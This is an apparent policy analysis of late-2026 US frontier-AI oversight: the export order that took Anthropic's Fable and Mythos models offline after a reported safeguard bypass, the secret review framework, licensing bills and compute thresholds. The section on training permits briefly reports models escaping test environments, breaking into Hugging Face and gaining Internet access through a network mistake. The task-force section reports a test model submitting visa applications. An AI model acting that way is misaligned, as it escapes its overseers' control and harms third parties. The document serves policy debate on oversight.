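The other four tools narrow the group of people who can develop AI, because each one withholds money from somebody. Supporters of public compute argue that it widens the group by letting universities and small companies do work they could never otherwise afford. Officials who allocate computing time still refuse some applicants, but most of them had no other way to get it.

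Whether this matters for AI depends on how much computing a project needs. The table shows how long each machine would take to train a model like V3 and a model that needs 10^26 operations, the level at which the abandoned rule of January 2025 would have controlled a model's weights. It assumes that the chips reach 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, which is fairly typical. The Energy Department announced the Equinox and Solstice machines in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

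| Computing resource | Chips | Model like V3 | Model with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| British entry-level award | 10,000 chip-hours | 0.4 percent of the work | 0.01 percent of the work |
| Isambard-AI, whole machine | 5,448 | 18 days | 1.5 years |
| Equinox, whole machine | 10,000 | 4 days | 4 months |
| Solstice, whole machine | 100,000 | 10 hours | 13 days |

An ordinary award is far too small to train a leading model, but many useful projects need much less computing time. Researchers can take a model with public weights and test its safety, study how it works or adapt it to a medical problem. Ten thousand chip-hours are enough for much of this work. Public compute makes a real difference to these researchers, and the planned NSF cuts could hurt them more than any rule on foreign ties.

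It does much less for competition with the leading companies. They train many experimental models before the final one and need more chips to serve customers, and the table leaves out both uses. They also pay salaries that universities cannot match. The government would have to give one team an entire machine for weeks while hundreds of other projects waited.

Solstice is the first public machine on the list that could train a very large model without a long wait. If the department built it as announced and used it to train such a model, officials would have to choose the team, and the country's largest public computer would serve a handful of people.

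## The 2026 government review of new AI models

The leading AI companies can pay for their own research and computers, but since June 2026 the US government has influenced when they release their best models. No law requires them to ask for approval. The government has relied on a voluntary review and on the companies' memory of one export order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every user for more than two weeks.

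The review is a milder control than a reactor license because it delays the release of a finished model but does not stop anyone from training one. It can still affect development. A company that cannot sell a model loses income that would help pay for the next one, and the June order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

### The executive order of June 2

Officials were worried about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos that could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades, then combine them into working attacks. It did not release the model to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave access to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their own systems, and then, in consultation with security agencies, to about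 40 more software companies.

On June 2 President Trump signed an order that made this kind of staged release a government program. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability and sets a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
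3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. They get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

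The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company plans to give a covered model to its partners on May 1, the government could have it from April 1. If the partners then spend six weeks repairing their software, the public gets the model in mid-June, about ten weeks after the government. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last.

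Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for access to models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). By the lowest estimates, America's lead over China is also 90 days. But a company can keep using a model for its own research before releasing it, so a delay reduces its sales more than it slows its technical progress.

A manufacturer could check a design against the published thresholds for supercomputers and chips, but an AI developer cannot be sure in advance whether a model will be covered, because the test is secret and nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training. Secrecy does make the test harder to evade. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below a published limit, and a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. The test covers only hacking, so a model that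 could help someone design a dangerous germ would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

### The Anthropic order, June 9 to July 1

Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over its exclusion from defense contracts, and it had annoyed security officials by widening access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The NSA was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls before the next release.

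On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious interest in harming the company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

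On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. By the company's account, it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. It warned of civil and criminal penalties.

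Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and letting even one foreigner use them would have broken the rule. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled and the order was still in force. On June 26 Lutnick partly relented, issuing a second letter that gave access to Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials could check a list of organizations but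 not the general public.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30 and that Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases, according to the company's own figures. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

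In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four commitments:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will notify officials quickly of serious bypasses or patterns of misuse.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
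- It will work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

These go further than the June 2 order, which concerned only hacking and made no demands on a company after release.

### Two accounts of the dispute

The government and Anthropic agree on most of the dates but little else. Officials mostly gave their side anonymously, for example in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, defended the order on the record, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his argument. Anthropic published its reply the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

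| Point in dispute | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before June 9 | Officials had made clear that Fable would be the first test of the new order | Officials knew of the release in advance and approved it |
| The company's response on June 12 | It dismissed the concerns and refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It got no details, only a deadline, and never refused to fix anything |
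| Danger of the bypass | It made a "cyber weapon" usable | It turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |

Even Anthropic's side was inconsistent about whether the government had given approval. A source close to the company first told reporters that the government "did not object", while Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) reports that the company claimed explicit approval. A written procedure would have left a record showing which was true, but the order was only a week old and agencies had until August to design one.

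Anthropic has the better evidence on the danger. It later gave the flaws in Amazon's report to other models, including weaker ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the report's one attack demonstration. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

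Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own. The tests show only that one report contained nothing new. A skilled attacker might still have got more from the same bypass, which is presumably what worried the officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026). Any evaluation of Amazon's findings must have been quick, since Lutnick's letter arrived a day after Jassy's call.

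Recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users was probably disproportionate to what anyone has shown. Press accounts quoted by Herrera and Nolan said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts think no current model has them. Anthropic pointed out that this standard would have stopped every new frontier model if applied evenly, but the administration did not apply it evenly. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not considered threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level.

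The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score close to zero on added ability. A standard written by the companies it applies to will need outside checking, but even a rough one would have given officials an option between doing nothing and a worldwide recall.

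### The legal basis of the order

The Commerce Department cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation lets it require a license for an item that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

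It used both through an "is informed" letter, the same kind of private notice that BIS had sent Nvidia about its chips. These letters take effect at once and need no public comment. Kessler told the House committee that they also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters usually concern sales to particular buyers suspected of weapons work, and that public rules often follow. This letter covered every foreigner, even though it relied on a regulation about Chinese and Russian intelligence services.

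The larger question is whether using a model counts as an export. The deemed-export rule applies to releases of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable over the Internet sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they got no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

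The government has two possible replies. The first is that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule exempts ordinary finished software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The second reply is that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained what someone needed to build a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking all use.

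The case for restrictions is strongest for model weights, which the abandoned chip rule of January 2025 also tried to control. Weights are technology in the ordinary sense, and an employee who can copy them can take the whole model. But that would have justified restricting only the foreign employees with access to the weights. Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees might be the people needed to fix the safeguards.

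Courts have limited power to review an order like this. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A challenger therefore has to show that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to accept officials' assessment of a security threat, as the appeals court did in September 2026 when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. They defer much less on what a statute means, especially since the Supreme Court told them in 2024 to interpret unclear statutes for themselves. Arguing that access is not an export would therefore be more likely to succeed than arguing that Fable was safe.

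Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some kinds of sanctions. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to block. In 1999, the government similarly announced looser encryption rules before a larger panel could rehear Daniel Bernstein's case. Both times, the government avoided a final ruling on how far it can license software.

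### The unpublished framework

The June 2 order gave agencies until the start of August to design the voluntary review. On August 3, a White House official said they had met the deadline, but the official would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when it would take effect (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other invited companies. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

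Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The exemption is convenient for universities and start-ups, many of which build on open models, but it makes less sense as a security measure. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but no company can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out the safeguards. A month's warning would therefore be most needed before the release of an open model as good at hacking as Mythos. The exemption did little harm while the best open models were well behind the closed ones, but that may not last. Chinese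 developers, who publish many of their models, have trailed the American leaders by an average of seven months, so one of them could be expected to match April's Mythos preview around November 2026. An American review could not delay a Chinese release, but it could delay an American open model of the same strength.

Smaller companies complained that the secrecy favored their large competitors. The invited companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, and at the August meeting they could read the final version but not copy or photograph it. Companies that were not invited did not know what the review involved, and Semafor reported concern that they might therefore not volunteer for it. Few small companies train models that could match Mythos, so the review would rarely delay them. They have more to lose from the choice of trusted partners, because a small security firm left off the list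 has to compete for weeks with rivals that already have the new model.

Two groups that usually disagree about regulation objected to the review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

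Thierer's description is fair for the most capable models. An official had already said in June that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reasonably asked how voluntary the review was after the order against Anthropic.

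The review of cryptography papers in the 1980s was more voluntary than the 2026 review. Authors knew the procedure, could appeal, and could publish even if they lost. An AI company that disagrees with a designation has no known way to appeal, and it has to consider how BIS might respond if it releases the model anyway. Some details of a test for hacking ability have to stay secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or how officials choose partners.

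On September 9, the White House still planned to keep the framework private, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), and no version appears to have been published by early December. Axios also found that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on harm a model causes before it is released. A breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had just drawn attention to that gap.

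The secrecy also makes it hard to tell which models the review has delayed. The two clearest cases date from June, before the August framework existed. The government reviewed Anthropic's models and a new one from OpenAI, which said that such reviews were not sustainable. Mayer Brown describes what appears to be the OpenAI release, on June 26, without naming the company. At the government's request, the developer first gave its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and expected wider release within weeks. No comparable delay under the August framework is publicly known, which could mean that reviews now fit into companies' normal schedules, or that companies prefer not to discuss them.

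### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models and rent out much of the computing power that others use, did not sign. The accord contains four commitments, with no dates for meeting them. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

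Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to work out how the government should handle the technology. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, is its chairman. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027.

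At that first meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will assess the dangers AI poses to computer systems and vital infrastructure, its possible misuse in biology and other dual-use fields, and "model control and accountability". Including biosecurity could eventually broaden a review that began with hacking alone. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

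The task force promised a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, bypassed safeguards and similar problems. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The warning system would fill part of the gap in the August framework, but the reports would go to officials, not the public.

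The accord got its first deadlines on December 3, after the task force met with the six companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

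A company can technically keep its promise to hire an auditor by December 31 without giving the auditor much to examine, and the schedule sets no date for finishing an audit. The pledges are voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no penalty for missing a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of the task force's vice chairs, may still have some leverage because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an outside safety audit that never really took place could face such a case.

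## Proposals to license AI developers

A licensing law would make something like the voluntary review of 2026 compulsory. Developers would need the government's permission before releasing a frontier model or, under the strictest proposal, before working on one. By early December 2026, members of Congress were circulating four proposals for tighter control, two of which would not require a license.

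Any of the four bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

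### Four proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of the proposals: the MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would create a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence.

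| Proposal | What needs approval | Who tests models | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent organizations | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No general license, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Nothing | Independent organizations | Yes |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI; superintelligence is illegal | The new department sets the review process | Yes |

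Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Its license is the most conventional of the four because developers would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model.

Under SAFE, models would be tested earlier, before a company's own staff use them. SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

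The *FRONTIER Act* would license testers instead of developers. Under its July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, catastrophic risk means harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A company could justify a sizable risk under this test by forecasting enormous benefits.

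Reporters describe the Ban Superintelligence Act differently. Cappelletti writes that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, while Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit to work on them. In either case, advanced development would pause until the new department had rules in place. The permanent ban depends on a very broad definition of superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes a system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some models already on sale arguably do.

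The proposals also differ in whom they cover. The July version of FRONTIER applied by company size, with thresholds of $50 million for developers and $5 billion for very large ones. PolicyRisk describes the upper figure as revenue, but the office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's original co-leader, tied coverage to spending on AI research and development. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, the secretary of the new department would define "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology improved.

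The proposed penalties range from fines to prison. The July version of FRONTIER set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A 2025 Senate bill, which congress.wiki reproduces, set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without complying with federal testing. SAFE also includes civil penalties and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Ban Superintelligence Act would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years and ten-year bans from working in the industry.

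SAFE's main weakness is that most of its requirements would begin 18 months after the president signed it, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest training runs would be nearly ten times bigger by the time those requirements took effect. The Ban Superintelligence Act would instead pause work first, until the new department wrote its rules. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by writing them slowly.

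Federal law could also replace state rules or add to them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for frontier AI. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws in exchange for a federal power to block models. MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER all leave stronger state laws in place. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under these three proposals, companies would still have to satisfy several governments, which removes one of their main reasons to support a federal law.

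### Approval to train and approval to release

A release license controls what reaches customers, but a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network mistake to get limited Internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*.

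A spy can also steal a model's weights before release, on the day training ends or earlier. A company can use an unreleased model to help design the next one. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, this may be the model's most important use.

SAFE partly addresses this because its evaluators would test a model before internal use. But only a training permit applies before the dangerous model exists. Unlike a release license, it could require an isolated network and protection for the weights from the first day of training, and could make the developer stop for tests at set points.

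A training permit would require officials to decide before they know what the model will be able to do. They could judge only the developer's plans and security, and they would have to review many runs that turn out to be harmless. If officials decided at release, they would have much better evidence, but the developer would already have spent the money and would press hard for approval, as reactor builders could under the 1954 act. It seems best to combine a simple training permit, mostly concerned with security, with a fuller review before internal use or release.

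Even the FRONTIER Act, in its July version, let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training as well as deployment in an emergency, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That power is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time.

Self-improvement is hard to define in a rule. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. Developers already use agents for such work, so a vague ban could stop ordinary engineering, or almost nothing if officials read it narrowly. He finds it more practical to require tests before a model helps develop its successor, though he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

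### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act does not require a license to train or release a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes a compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

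Under MONITOR, a developer must wait for officials' approval. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a model unless officials intervene, so an overworked regulator delays nobody but may miss a dangerous model. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which leaves the Commission poorly placed to deal with an accident during training.

China already has something close to a release license. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under the official testing standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it is not supposed to answer, many of them political. China's system shows that a government can review hundreds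 of AI services before release, but screening answers for forbidden content is much easier than testing whether a model can hack a power grid.

### Training-compute thresholds

A licensing law has to define which models need a license, and lawmakers have mostly used the number of computing operations in training. The two common thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, differ in legal status.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", which triggers the duty to notify the European Commission and stricter safety rules. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The US Treasury uses the same threshold in its ban on investment in Chinese AI, but has proposed to drop it.

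No federal rule in force in the United States imposes requirements on AI developers based on a training threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above that level, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The chip rule issued that month would have controlled the weights of such models, but the government never enforced it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill reproduced in Georgetown's AI policy archive, AGORA, used the same threshold and never passed. California's SB 53 applies above this threshold, as will a New York law due to take effect in January 2027, but neither requires a license.

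The hardware needed for 10^26 operations can be estimated from Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent use, the rate assumed earlier for public supercomputers, it does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds.

One chip in 90 days: 4 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

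A 90-day training run would need about 3,200 chips to reach 10^25 operations and about 32,000 to reach 10^26. Renting 32,000 chips for that long would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its V3 model. A threshold of 10^26 therefore exempts nearly every university and start-up, and officials can reasonably hope to find the data centers that reach it.

### Better algorithms

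A fixed compute threshold misses more models over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. The table applies this rate to a model that takes exactly 10^26 operations to train when a law takes effect.

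| Years after the law takes effect | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 500 |

After four years, a developer could build the same model with a sixty-fourth of the compute, far below the threshold. The 2024 bill asked the Commerce Department to recommend changes to its definition at least every two years. By the first deadline, the compute needed could have fallen to an eighth.

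The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated 5 to 14 months for each halving, or a 3- to 28-fold drop in two years. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the gain came from adopting the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that its advantage grows with the amount of compute. A group with a few hundred chips has therefore benefited much less than average, so the table overstates small developers' gains. However, Ho's data end in 2023, and progress may be faster now that AI does part of the research.

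Training compute also doesn't reflect the capability a developer can gain by training a small model on a larger model's answers, or by letting a model think for longer when answering.

A fixed training-compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models, because compute keeps getting cheaper and developers use more of it. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If each review took ten evaluators two months, reviewing 100 models a year would require about 170 full-time evaluators, most of them working on models behind the frontier.

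Lawmakers could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but that would cover still more harmless models. Raising it would keep the workload down but let older dangerous abilities spread. Regulators faced the same choice with the supercomputer rules in the 1990s. It is therefore better to use compute only to decide which developers must report and undergo testing, and to base any refusal on the test results. The Commission's power to designate a smaller model is also useful, because a model that can design a dangerous virus may need relatively little compute.

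### Large companies and small ones

Opponents often argue that licensing protects large companies from competition. An application that costs $10 million to prepare would add 7 percent to the cost of a $140 million training run, but would be a negligible expense for a company that spends tens of billions. Delay also does more harm to a start-up with only one product to sell.

Sponsors answer that small firms would not need a license. In the release from Obernolte's office, a supporter of the July FRONTIER bill says it lets "smaller innovators" build products instead of dealing with red tape. This is a good answer for firms far below the threshold, but not for the few trying to catch up with the leaders, who are the competitors that matter most to an established company.

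However, the leading companies' support for strict licensing is mixed. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. But in October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Large companies may gain more from a weak federal law that prevents a strict one than from a license that keeps rivals out.

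### Open-weight models

Review before release matters most for open models, but developers can meet many licensing conditions only while they control the model. The bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would require a way to shut down an AI system, which a developer cannot do for copies on other people's computers. A law that applied the same conditions to everyone would in practice ban the most capable open models.

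Universities and small companies would lose the most from such a ban. A regulator could instead remove an open model's safeguards, test it as an attacker would use it, and allow its release if it adds little to what people can already do. This would still block some open models that a closed developer could sell, but only because releasing them openly would be riskier.

### Foreign developers

An American licensing requirement cannot stop a company in China from training a model, but the government can regulate access to that model in the United States. The 2024 bill covered models "accessible to users in the United States" wherever the developer was based. This approach gives officials some leverage over a foreign company with American customers, but very little over one that posts its model weights online and does no further business in the country.

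Opponents conclude that licensing would give China the lead. The extent to which they are right depends on what needs approval. A two-month wait for a training permit could cut two months from the American models' lead of about seven months. A two-month wait before release would reduce sales, but the developer could still use the model for research unless the law also covered internal use, as the SAFE draft does. The delay could be justified if the review prevented a disaster or the theft of the model's weights, since theft would erase the lead. It would be hard to justify if the reviewing office were slow and rarely found problems.

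### Finding qualified testers

Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, far less than leading AI researchers can earn at the companies they would inspect. SAFE would be the hardest to staff because its evaluators would be government employees working inside every covered company.

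Private testers would reduce the need for government experts but not remove it, because an office that cannot judge a model would also have trouble judging whether somebody else has tested it well. The LessWrong post lists the jobs that the July FRONTIER bill gave a single new office, including licensing testers, withdrawing their licenses, processing their reports, reviewing the law's thresholds, handling confidential accident reports and advising the secretary on emergency orders.

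Private testers may also be too lenient with the companies that pay them. Lorica compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings. The July bill included conflict-of-interest rules, according to PolicyRisk. A stronger remedy would have the regulator collect a fee from the developer and choose the tester. Lorica prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested products against independent standards for more than a century. But electrical appliances change slowly, and an AI tester would have to keep inventing new tests.

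### Constitutional challenges

A developer who was denied a license would probably argue that the law restrains speech in advance. Bernstein's case against the encryption rules did not settle that question.

An AI licensing law with clear criteria, deadlines and fast appeals would be much easier to defend than the export order against Anthropic, which had none of these. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because it did not assure exhibitors of a quick decision in court. The justices required the censor to carry the burden of proof, act within a short fixed time and get prompt review by a judge. Jacobs's office promises "due process" in SAFE.

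It is also unclear whether the First Amendment protects AI models. Unlike source code, which people write and read, a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a message. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. If higher courts disagree, requiring a permit to train a model may be easier to defend than requiring one to release it, because running thousands of chips in a data center looks like industrial activity, while posting weights online looks like publishing.

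The Ban Superintelligence Act also raises a Fourth Amendment problem. According to Wilkins, it would give the secretary complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure. The amendment usually requires a warrant or a chance to object before such a search. Courts make an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Congress could probably solve this by letting companies contest an inspection before a judge.

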